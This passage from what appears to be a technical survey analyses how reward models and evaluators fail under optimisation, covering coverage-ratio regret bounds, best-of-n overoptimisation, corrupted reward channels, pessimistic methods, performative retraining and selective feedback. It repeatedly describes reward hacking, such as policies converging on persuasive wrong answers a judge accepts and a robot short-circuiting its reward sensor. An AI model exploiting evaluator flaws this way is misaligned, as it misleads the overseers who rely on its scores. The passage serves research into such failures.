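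The tests used three datasets, in which 5% of the training labels were kept correct and the rest could be flipped, with a probability that varied between outputs. On HelpSteer, a set of rated answers, the resulting reward model explained 34.3% of the variation in the correct labels, compared with only 10.0% with a single error rate for all outputs. Policies trained with the corrected reward models also scored higher on safety tests.

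This is good evidence for using separate rates, but the method estimates them on a fixed dataset before the policy changes. It also assumes that J is positive for every output, which excludes the most dangerous errors. Evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of preference-based reinforcement learning in which the noise depended on features of the items compared. In some settings, this noise seriously weakened a leading noise-robust method, and a method without explicit denoising often did better.

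The judge in the first section accepted 90% of correct answers but also 55% of false arguments in tidy numbered steps. If a developer can recognise the tidy layout, they can use separate rates for tidy answers, where J is 0.35. An accepted tidy answer then receives 1.29 and a rejected one −1.57, so wrong tidy answers receive zero on average. This works as long as the rates are accurate and J isn't zero. If J is zero for some kind of output, the verdict contains no information about whether such an output is correct, and no correction can recover that information.

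The developer also has to measure the error rates again as the policy changes, because new mistakes can appear within each kind of output. *Noise-corrected GRPO* gives a formula for how many gold labels are enough. About 1,800 correct and 1,800 wrong tidy answers would be enough to estimate a J of 0.35 to within 20%, with 95% confidence. The developer would need a similar sample for every other kind of output, and new samples at each later measurement. If the policy starts making a new kind of persuasive error between measurements, the correction will use error rates measured on different mistakes.

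## Which performance bounds fail when the data follow the learner?

A bound fails if it assumes that an evaluator's average error on earlier outputs will be the same on the outputs the model produces after training. Classical bounds for independent, identically distributed data can make this assumption because a classifier doesn't change its inputs. Weaker bounds still hold for policies, and most of them depend on the coverage ratio, the largest factor by which a policy makes any output more probable than it was in the labelled data.

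### From average error to regret

Suppose people label outputs from a starting policy π₀, and a developer fits a reward model to the labels. Let r(y) be the true reward of output y, between 0 and 1, and r̂(y) the reward model's score. The reward model's average error is

ε = average of |r̂(y) − r(y)| over outputs from π₀

The coverage ratio C(π) of another policy π is the largest value of π(y)/π₀(y) over all outputs y. When π generates the outputs instead of π₀, the error on y counts π(y)/π₀(y) times as much in the average. The average error under π is therefore at most C(π)ε.

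Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the policy with the highest average score. Write J for a policy's average true reward and Ĵ for its average score. The developer's regret is the true reward lost by ending up with π̂ instead of π*:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher average score than π̂. The other two are the reward model's errors on π* and π̂, which are at most C(π*)ε and C(π̂)ε. This gives

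regret ≤ ε × [C(π*) + C(π̂)]

C(π*) is often moderate. If π₀ answers a question correctly 20% of the time, a policy that gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions, is always correct and has a ratio of 5.

C(π̂) has no such limit. Suppose π₀ writes a certain worthless output once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 1. All other scores are correct, and the highest of them is 0.9. Then ε is 0.0001, but the policy with the highest average score always writes the worthless output. That policy has a coverage ratio of 10,000 and a regret of 0.9. If π₀ wrote the output once in a billion attempts, ε would be one in a billion and the regret would still be 0.9. Low error on the labelled data therefore does not guarantee low regret unless C(π̂) is limited.

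A developer also cannot expect to find an imperfect reward that is safe to optimise without limit. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the average of one while lowering the average of the other. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites their proof that, over all possible policies, two reward functions are unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when one is constant.

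### Picking the best of n samples

In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs from π₀ and keeps the one with the highest score. An output y can be kept only if it is among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most nπ₀(y). The coverage ratio is therefore at most n.

Suppose 0.1% of outputs have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all others. Best-of-n returns a flawed output whenever at least one of the n samples has the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the KL divergence from π₀, computed with the standard formula ln n − (n − 1)/n.

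| Samples (n) | Selections with the flaw | Increase over a single sample | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1× | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10× | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 95× | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 632× | 5.9 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 993× | 7.5 |

A developer who inspected 500 ordinary outputs beforehand would have a 61% chance of seeing no flawed one.

The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when the coverage ratio is very large. Suppose a policy samples from π₀ 99% of the time and otherwise produces one fixed output that π₀ produces once in a billion attempts. Its KL divergence is about 0.15, but its coverage ratio is about 10 million.

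The largest value of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) can exaggerate the danger, because a single rare output determines it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses an average coverage ratio, which averages π(y)/π₀(y) over outputs drawn from π. If π makes one output 1,000 times as probable as π₀ does, but produces it only 1% of the time, the average ratio is about 11.

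Let C̄ be the average ratio of the best policy and e the reward model's root-mean-square error on outputs from π₀. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most

C̄/n + e√n

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that they include a good output, which shrinks the term C̄/n, but also that they include a badly overrated one, which increases the term e√n. With the best choice of n, the regret is of order e^(2/3) when C̄ is fixed, or about 0.01 if e is 0.001. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n cannot do better in general. No method can guarantee a regret below e√C̄/4 on every problem, so any guarantee must depend on coverage to some extent.

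### Corrupted rewards

In the flaw example, 0.1% of outputs were enough to ruin most selections. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already studied this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), for an agent that moves between states and observes a possibly false reward in each. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. For a language model, the states would be outputs and the observed rewards would be the evaluator's scores.

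If any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both environments, and any behaviour that earns a high true reward in one earns a low true reward in the other.

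Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't by itself prevent high regret. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. An agent that maximises the observed reward can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/N per step, where N is the number of states that might be corrupt, or 0.99 when N is 100. A Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one can do just as badly, because the state that looks best may be corrupt and the agent has no other information about it.

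Everitt and colleagues get a much better bound by making the agent less selective. Their "quantilising" agent chooses at random among all states with an observed reward of at least δ. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, δ can be set to 1 − √0.001, or about 0.968. Their assumption that high rewards are common implies that at least 3.2% of states qualify, so at most 0.1/3.2, or about 3.2%, of the qualifying states are corrupt. The rest have a true reward of at least 0.968, so the average true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, and the regret is at most about 0.06.

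This works because it limits the coverage ratio. An agent that chooses evenly among 3.2% of the states is about 32 times as likely to choose each of them as an agent that chooses evenly among all states. The corrupt share of its choices can therefore rise from 0.1% to 3.2%, but not to 63%. If good states were as rare as corrupt ones, however, half of the agent's choices could be corrupt.

If at most q states distort what the agent observes, it can also recover the true rewards by observing each state's reward from more than 2q other states, because most of those observations must be correct. This approach suits a broken sensor better than a mistaken judge, since a persuasive false argument could mislead the judge from every viewpoint. Everitt and colleagues say that a supervisor's misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

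### Pessimism removes one of the ratios

A more cautious way of using the same labels can remove C(π̂) from the bound. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved this in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features of the output, assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

Maximum likelihood is the usual way to fit the weights to the recorded choices. With d features and n comparisons, the error in these weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). But this measure of error counts only the ways the compared answers differed, so the weights can still be badly wrong for answers the data hardly cover.

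Suppose a dataset contains thousands of comparisons between answers A and B, which show that A is better. Answer C appears only once, against A. People prefer A to C 70% of the time, so there is a 30% chance that C wins that comparison. If it does, maximum likelihood sets C's score as far above A's as the model allows, and a policy that always writes the top-scored answer will write C. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, C's true score is 0.85 below A's, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.25, no matter how many more times A and B are compared.

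The pessimistic method considers all the weights that the data leave plausible and values each policy by its lowest average reward under any of them. Call this value J_low(π). If the true weights are among the plausible ones, J_low(π) is never above J(π). Now let π̂ be the policy with the highest J_low. Then

J(π̂) ≥ J_low(π̂) ≥ J_low(π*)

and therefore

regret ≤ J(π*) − J_low(π*)

The right-hand side depends only on how uncertain the value of the best policy is, given the data. In the example, a single comparison can't rule out a low score for C, so the pessimistic method chooses A. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four possible actions in which maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1. With high probability, the pessimistic policy's loss in that example shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also prove that, up to a constant factor, no method has a better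 worst-case guarantee when the data cover the best policy equally well.

Huang and colleagues apply the same principle to sampling. Their method gives output y a probability of

π₀(y) × max{0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β}

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the weight rises only linearly with the score, the coverage ratio is at most about 1/β for scores between 0 and 1. (The usual KL penalty makes it rise exponentially.) With a suitable β, the regret is of order e√C̄, the best possible, and drawing more samples cannot push it above that bound. The catch is that choosing this β requires knowing both e and C̄. On GSM8K, best-of-n became less accurate beyond a certain n even as the reward model's scores rose, while the pessimistic method's accuracy held up.

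Pessimism protects against a lack of data, but not against a consistent bias in the labels. If people reliably prefer persuasive false arguments, more comparisons will make the reward model more certain that those arguments are better. The true reward is then no longer among the plausible ones, J_low can exceed J, and the proof fails. (Zhu and colleagues also see their result as a rationale for penalties that keep a policy near its starting point, which a later section covers.)

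### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

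The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are fitted separately for each method. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. According to the formulas, the whole gain disappears at 2 times the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

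These declines occurred without any labelling errors, because the gold model always marked the answer with the higher gold score as better. The proxies' errors came from limited data and model size. More data and larger proxies gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The policy's size mattered less. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

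The shape of the curves is also evidence about the kind of error. Gao and colleagues consider a score equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for higher scores then always raises the expected true reward, though by less than the score rises. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, the expected true reward rises half as much as the score. Such noise cannot make the gold score fall, so the proxies' errors must have had a different distribution or depended on the output.

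Later work found similar curves in other settings. Methods such as DPO have no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits them, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across methods and model sizes. It adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

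Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers has produced similar results. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model that scores individual reasoning steps supplied the reward for whole answers, and the policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. In another, the reward from a fine-tuned judge began to diverge from correctness around training step 450.

### How much optimisation the data can support

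Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain over the starting policy is at most

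σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit involving M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data say nothing about the rest. The developer can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the highest of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. A developer should therefore let K grow roughly in line with ln M. With a smaller K, some of the information in the data goes unused, and with a larger one the policy may overoptimise.

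To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. The curve flattens quickly, since a 500-fold increase in M raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because a curve based on ln M explained 99.0%.

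Random label noise did not change the pattern much. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, but the √(ln M) curve still explained 95–96% of the variation for the two smaller proxies. The theoretical upper limit is the same with and without such noise.

Neither the theory nor the experiment covers the case where a developer keeps collecting labels on the policy's latest outputs. The theory assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the answers' rewards. The experiment used a fixed set of comparisons, and it selected or reweighted outputs from the starting policy instead of training a new one. New labels could therefore allow more optimisation than this limit suggests.

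### When retraining changes the data

Developers who collect labels in rounds, as Meta did for *Llama 2*, fit each model to data that the previous one influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of such feedback. In its example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) its loss on data point z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

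PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it brings about, so retraining it on that data would leave it unchanged.

The stable value of a model's parameter under retraining can differ from the optimal value, even in a simple case. Suppose X is +1 or −1, and a forecaster predicts that a coin will land heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The forecast also influences the coin, whose actual probability of heads is 1/2 + 0.2X + 0.25θX. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on, approaching the stable value of 0.267. There, the forecasts match the coin's actual probabilities, and the average squared error is 0.179. At the optimal value, θ = 0.4, the forecasts are too extreme, but the error is only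 0.170 because more extreme forecasts make the coin more predictable. Retraining on past data doesn't account for this effect.

Retraining converges if the data don't react too strongly to the model. Let τ be the sensitivity of the data, meaning that a change of one unit in θ moves the distribution by at most τ units. (The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.) Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss in θ, and b the maximum rate at which its gradient changes with θ or with the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most τb/γ. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable point if

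τ < γ/b

If τb/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least 1,024-fold. Without the condition, retraining may never converge. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

Convergence doesn't make the stable point good. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which it is the worst possible model. With particular numbers, let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the loss be −θz + θ²/2, and let every data point z equal 0.75θ. Here γ and b are both 1 and τ is 0.75, so retraining converges. The model with the lowest loss on the current data is θ = z, so each round multiplies θ by 0.75 and brings it closer to 0. But the performative risk is

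PR(θ) = −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ²

which is highest at θ = 0. A developer who starts at θ = 1 has a risk of −0.25, and every round of retraining raises it towards 0. In general, this example converges to the worst model whenever τ is between γ/(2b) and γ/b.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal points are at most 2Lτ/γ apart, where L is the greatest rate at which the loss changes with the data. In Miller and colleagues' example, L is 1 and the bound is 1.5. The optimal points, θ = 1 and θ = −1, are 1 away from the stable point, so the bound rules out nothing.

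These theorems don't directly cover language models, because a neural network's loss generally lacks the required curvature. They also take the loss as given, so even a performatively optimal policy can be bad if the loss comes from an imperfect evaluator. For example, the judge described earlier slightly favours persuasive wrong answers, so the optimal policy under that judge gives only such answers.

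The table lists guarantees for fixed data and what replaces them when the data follow the learner. The guarantee for robust DPO comes from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues.

| Guarantee for fixed data | Assumption that fails | Weaker guarantee that replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on new data equals average error on the labelled distribution, ε | The distribution of inputs stays the same | The error is at most C(π̂)ε, and the regret is at most ε[C(π*) + C(π̂)] |
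| Misleading labels on a share ε of inputs cost at most ε in accuracy | That share stays the same | The loss is at most nε for best-of-n, but can approach 1 without a limit on optimisation |
| The candidate with the lowest noisy loss has the lowest true loss | All candidates face the same inputs and noise | For each prompt, acceptance rates still rank policies correctly if errors are random and J is positive |
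| With enough comparisons, a maximum-likelihood reward model leads to a good policy | The comparisons cover every output that the policy might favour | A pessimistic policy's regret depends only on how well the data cover the best policy |
| Robust DPO's regret shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) | All pairs come from the starting model and have the same flip rate | For random flips at a known rate, the corrected loss is still right on average for each pair, but the regret bound no longer follows |
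| Choosing from more samples never lowers the expected true reward | The highest scores are accurate | Best-of-n's regret can grow with √n, but pessimistic sampling keeps it bounded |
| Maximising the observed reward also maximises the true reward | Observed rewards are right on average | If at most q of N states are corrupt and high rewards are common, quantilising limits regret to 1 − (1 − √(q/N))² |
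| Fitting a model to enough data gives the best available model | The data don't depend on the model | If τ < γ/b, retraining converges to a stable point within 2Lτ/γ of the optimum |

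## What goes wrong when only the outputs a model samples get feedback?

Even a perfect evaluator provides no information about outputs it never sees. A model may therefore fail to learn a correct method that it rarely tries, and one mistaken rejection can make it stop trying a method that works. Developers can give more weight to the rare outputs they have labelled, but this can't supply missing labels or correct wrong ones.

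*ContextRL* (2026) separates two conditions for learning: the policy has to reach a correct answer, and the evaluator has to recognise it. If each sample is correct with probability p, a group of G samples contains at least one correct answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G

If each sample independently has probability p of being correct, the chance that a group of n samples contains at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, this is 7.7% for 8 samples and 47% for 64. The evaluator's error rates don't appear in the formula, so a better evaluator doesn't help with groups that contain no correct answer.

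### Older forms of the problem

A news site can record whether a reader clicks on the articles it recommends, but not whether the reader would have clicked on others. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) calls such records "bandit feedback". (The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler only learns what the chosen machine pays.) A label in an ordinary dataset gives much more information, because "truck" also rules out "car" and every other class. A verdict on one answer to a mathematics problem does not show how the evaluator would judge other answers.

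Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied one-sided feedback in *Apple tasting* (2000). A learner looks at each apple and either tastes or discards it. It discovers its mistake if it tastes a rotten apple, but not if it discards a good one.

To find such mistakes, the learner has to taste some apples that it expects to be rotten. Suppose that with full feedback it would taste at most M₊ rotten apples and discard at most M₋ good ones. If it now tastes a share ε of the apples it would otherwise discard, it wastes at most εT tastings over T apples. It also discards about 1/ε good apples before it discovers each of the M₋ errors. The total, εT + M₋/ε, is smallest when ε = √(M₋/T). This is the idea behind a bound that Helmbold and colleagues proved, and which Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, state as

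expected mistakes ≤ M₊ + 2√(TM₋)

If M₊ is 10 and M₋ is 4, the bound is 410 mistakes over 10,000 apples, compared with 14 with full feedback. Over a million apples it is 4,010.

Raman and colleagues show that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. If only one of infinitely many kinds of apple is good, a learner with full feedback makes at most one mistake, but with one-sided feedback the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to √T. If only one kind is rotten, the learner makes at most one mistake in either setting. One-sided feedback therefore adds the most mistakes when good cases are rare, as correct answers to a hard problem usually are.

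Courts face a similar difficulty with bail, because they learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) addresses this with a method called contraction, which takes the defendants whom lenient judges released and checks which of them a model would have detained. This works because a stricter rule only removes cases, and the outcomes of the remaining ones are known. Similarly, labels on a policy's outputs can show what would happen if a developer filtered some of them out, but not what would happen if the policy started writing new ones.

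Selective labels can mislead even if every label is correct and the population never changes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example, which we can read as a lender with two groups of applicants. Everyone would repay. The model has a single parameter θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) for the smaller group, which makes up 10% of applicants, and 1/(1 + e^θ) for the larger one. With everyone's labels, the best choice is θ = 0, which predicts 50% for both groups. But a lender who starts with any θ above 0 accepts only the smaller group, sees that they all repay, and retrains to θ = B. If B is 5, the model then gives the larger group a 0.7% chance of repaying. (A model that could treat the groups separately would avoid this particular error, but would still have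 no labels for the larger group.)

The lender at least sees the applications it rejects. A policy that never writes a certain proof leaves no record of it at all.

### Correct answers that the policy rarely tries

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) recorded this in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps on mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late.

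Part of that rise may be harmless. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight answers right in 43% of groups, and has little left to learn there. But a policy that solves it 5% of the time gets all eight wrong in 66% of groups, and those attempts don't show what would have worked. In both cases the penalty for moving away from the reference model still applies. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined 190 problems that a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts, and found that this penalty dominated the updates.

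In Rad and colleagues' equation, a policy with zero probability of a correct answer stays at zero. Language models, however, give every permitted text a probability above zero, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*. The practical question is whether a correct answer is probable enough to appear in the available number of samples.

Wu and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR by counting the questions each answered correctly at least once in up to 16,384 attempts. Out of 3,404 questions, one 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 48 and lost 175. Chance alone would make gains and losses about equally common, so the imbalance suggests a real loss. On a leg-counting task, training raised the success rate with one attempt from 4% to 28%, but lowered the share of questions solved within 1,024 attempts from 40% to 30%. Most models had small losses, keeping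 93–99% of the questions they could solve before.

Learning only from sampled outputs probably contributes to these losses. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways. One was imitating written solutions, which the model doesn't have to find by sampling, and the other was DAPO, a relative of GRPO. On the Minerva mathematics test, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and imitation scored 36.0%, but with 256 attempts imitation scored 66.9% and DAPO 55.2%. DAPO caused a net loss of solvable questions on four of six tests, and imitation on none. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

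An unsampled answer can lose probability even though no evaluator has rejected it. Suppose that each possible output has its own score, and that a sampled group contains only two distinct outputs, one correct and one wrong. A GRPO step raises the correct output's score, lowers the wrong output's score and leaves all other scores unchanged. If the correct output was already the more common of the two, it gains more probability than the wrong one loses. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the difference comes from the unsampled outputs, including other correct ones. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) also identifies correct but unexplored outputs as the main obstacle to improvement, and notes that very rare ones stay unsampled even in large groups.

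After training, a model may still be able to carry out a method that it no longer starts. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) measured how training changed the probability of each part of 1,530 valid solutions to arithmetic tasks. The probability fell most at the first number, which determines the approach. Training had made the model less likely to begin alternative solutions but had not damaged its ability to finish them.

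A model that repeatedly fails a problem may still learn to solve it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems on which a model had failed all of its first eight attempts. The model later solved about 65% of them at least once. Some of these successes must come from having more attempts, but the model's average accuracy on the problems also rose. Because the same parameters are used for every problem, training on one can make the right approach to another more probable. Yang and colleagues saw a related effect when half of the answer keys were wrong. Early in training, accuracy rose about as fast on the mislabelled problems as on the others.

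### Early rejections that nobody corrects

Suppose that half of all raters would approve a certain output. A developer shows it to one rater, and to a second only if the first approves. There are three possible records:

| Verdicts | Probability | Average recorded approval |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 50% | 0 |
| Approved, then rejected | 25% | 0.5 |
| Approved twice | 25% | 1 |

The expected average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, below the true approval rate of 0.5. This error arises even with unbiased raters, because an initial disapproval ends the test, while an initial approval leads to another verdict that may lower the average.

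Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this happens in general. They assume that better results so far never make an option less likely to be sampled next, and that the results of an option that isn't chosen don't affect the choice among the others. The expected average for each option is then at most its true mean, with equality only if its results have no influence on how often it is sampled. In their simplest case, a researcher samples two options once each and then samples the better one again, choosing the first if they tie. If the options succeed with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, the bias for the first is

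−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁) μ₂

With μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = 1, this is −0.125, which gives the same 0.375 as in the table.

Revisiting neglected options reduces the bias in their estimated averages. Nie and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with three options and 500 rounds. With a method that favours options with few samples, the bias for the best option soon approached zero. With a greedy method, which always picks the option with the best average so far, the bias levelled off below zero because the method sometimes stops picking the best option after a bad start.

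GRPO doesn't store an average for each output, but rejecting an output makes the policy less likely to write it again, which delays the next verdict on it. If errors are random, a false acceptance tends to correct itself, because the policy writes the output more often and most of the new verdicts are right. A false rejection of a rare output may last a long time. With output-dependent errors, by contrast, false acceptances did more harm. If the evaluator wrongly accepts an output every time, writing it more often doesn't correct the error.

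### Why the best score is usually too high

Choosing the output with the highest score creates an error in the other direction. Suppose ten outputs each have a true approval rate of 0.5, and four raters judge each one. Each output has a 1/16 chance of getting all four approvals, so there is a 48% chance that at least one of the ten does. The expected top score is about 0.86. If four new raters judged the winner, its expected score would be 0.5.

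Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It affects developers who train on the highest-scored of several outputs, or who keep the highest-scored of several versions of a model and report that score. With 16 raters per output, the expected top score falls to 0.69, still well above 0.5. If the outputs really differ in quality, the winner is probably better than average, but its score overstates the difference.

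Rarely sampled outputs are the most likely to get misleadingly high scores by chance. If the true approval rate is 0.5, an output with one rating has a 50% chance of a perfect score, compared with 6% for one with four ratings. Nie and colleagues distinguish this bias, which comes from selecting which results to report, from the one they study, which comes from selecting which data to collect. A dataset can contain both biases, making most outputs look worse than they are and the reported winner look better than it is.

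### Wrong answer keys that the policy can match

Selective feedback can also protect a policy from some wrong answer keys. A wrong key is active if the policy can produce a matching answer and inactive if it can't. Yang and colleagues compared the two by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive errors, they replaced correct keys with text that the model was unlikely to write. For active errors, they used wrong answers that the model had just given. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests, on which the model scored 24.8 before this training.

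| Share of keys that are wrong | Inactive errors | Active errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

When 90% of the keys were wrong, the model still gained 11 points from the remaining 80 problems if the errors were inactive, but ended up worse than before training if they were active. With 30% to 70% of the keys wrong, scores under the two kinds of error differed by less than two points on these tests. The gap was wider on three tests of other subjects, at about eight points with 50% or 70% wrong and 26 points with 90% wrong.

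Active and inactive keys differ only in degree, since a language model gives every text some probability. A policy that gives the wrong key's answer 1% of the time will match it at least once in about 8% of groups of eight. The random whole numbers in Zhu and Kang's experiment were probably weakly active in this way.

Sampling also undermines a standard way of finding wrong labels. Small-loss selection keeps the examples that a model fits easily, on the theory that wrong labels are harder to fit. In RLVR, a small loss often means the answers in a group were all correct or all wrong, which makes the group useless for training. With 50% active errors, small-loss selection lowered the average score from 35.5 to 18.1.

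### Reweighting the labelled outputs

If a developer has labelled outputs from one policy, π₀, and wants to know how a different policy, π, would perform, the labelled sample contains the outputs in the wrong proportions. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by counting each output in proportion to how much more often π would write it. For n outputs yᵢ with rewards rᵢ, the estimate is

(1/n) × the sum of rᵢ π(yᵢ)/π₀(yᵢ)

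This works because each output y appears in the sample with probability π₀(y) and its reward is then multiplied by π(y)/π₀(y), so its expected contribution is π(y)r(y). Summing over all outputs gives the average reward under π, provided that π₀ can produce every output that π can.

The estimate is right on average, but its variance can be very large. Suppose only one output earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, π produces that output half the time, and π₀ produces it with probability p. Each sample then contributes 0.5/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the variance per sample is 0.25(1 − p)/p.

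| Probability under π₀ | Weight | Standard deviation per sample | Samples needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1.5 | 900 |
| 1% | 50 | 5.0 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 15.8 | 99,900 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 50.0 | 999,900 |

With 1,000 samples and p = 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that the output never appears, and the estimate is then 0. If it appears three times, the estimate is 1.5, which is impossible for a success rate. (The largest possible weight is the coverage ratio from the previous section.)

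Developers can limit the variance by capping the weights, but this introduces bias. In this example, a cap of 50 reduces the standard deviation to 1.6 but also reduces the expected estimate from 0.5 to 0.05. If p is zero, no weight helps. Swaminathan and Joachims note that one can then easily construct cases where learning stays suboptimal even with unlimited data.

They also found that the estimate can fail as a training objective. If all recorded losses are positive, a policy that avoids every output in the log has an estimated loss of zero and looks perfect. To prevent this, they shift the losses so that an unseen output counts as badly as possible, and they penalise estimates with high variance. Like the pessimistic methods in the previous section, this favours policies that the data are informative about.

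Reweighting does not correct the evaluator's errors. If the rewards are an evaluator's verdicts, the weighted average estimates how often the evaluator would accept the new policy's outputs, whether or not they are correct. For example, the earlier judge accepted 95% of persuasive wrong answers, which made up 1% of the original outputs. If a new policy writes only persuasive wrong answers, each one in the original data gets a weight of 100, and with enough data the estimate approaches 0.95, even though the policy's true accuracy is zero.

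Training on fresh outputs from the current policy makes the weights unnecessary, because those outputs already occur in the right proportions. But outputs that the current policy doesn't sample still get no feedback.

### Step labels that depend on the policy

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Human labels for the steps are expensive, so developers often estimate them by having a policy continue the solution several times from a given step. "Hard" estimation labels the step correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, while "soft" estimation uses the share of continuations that do.

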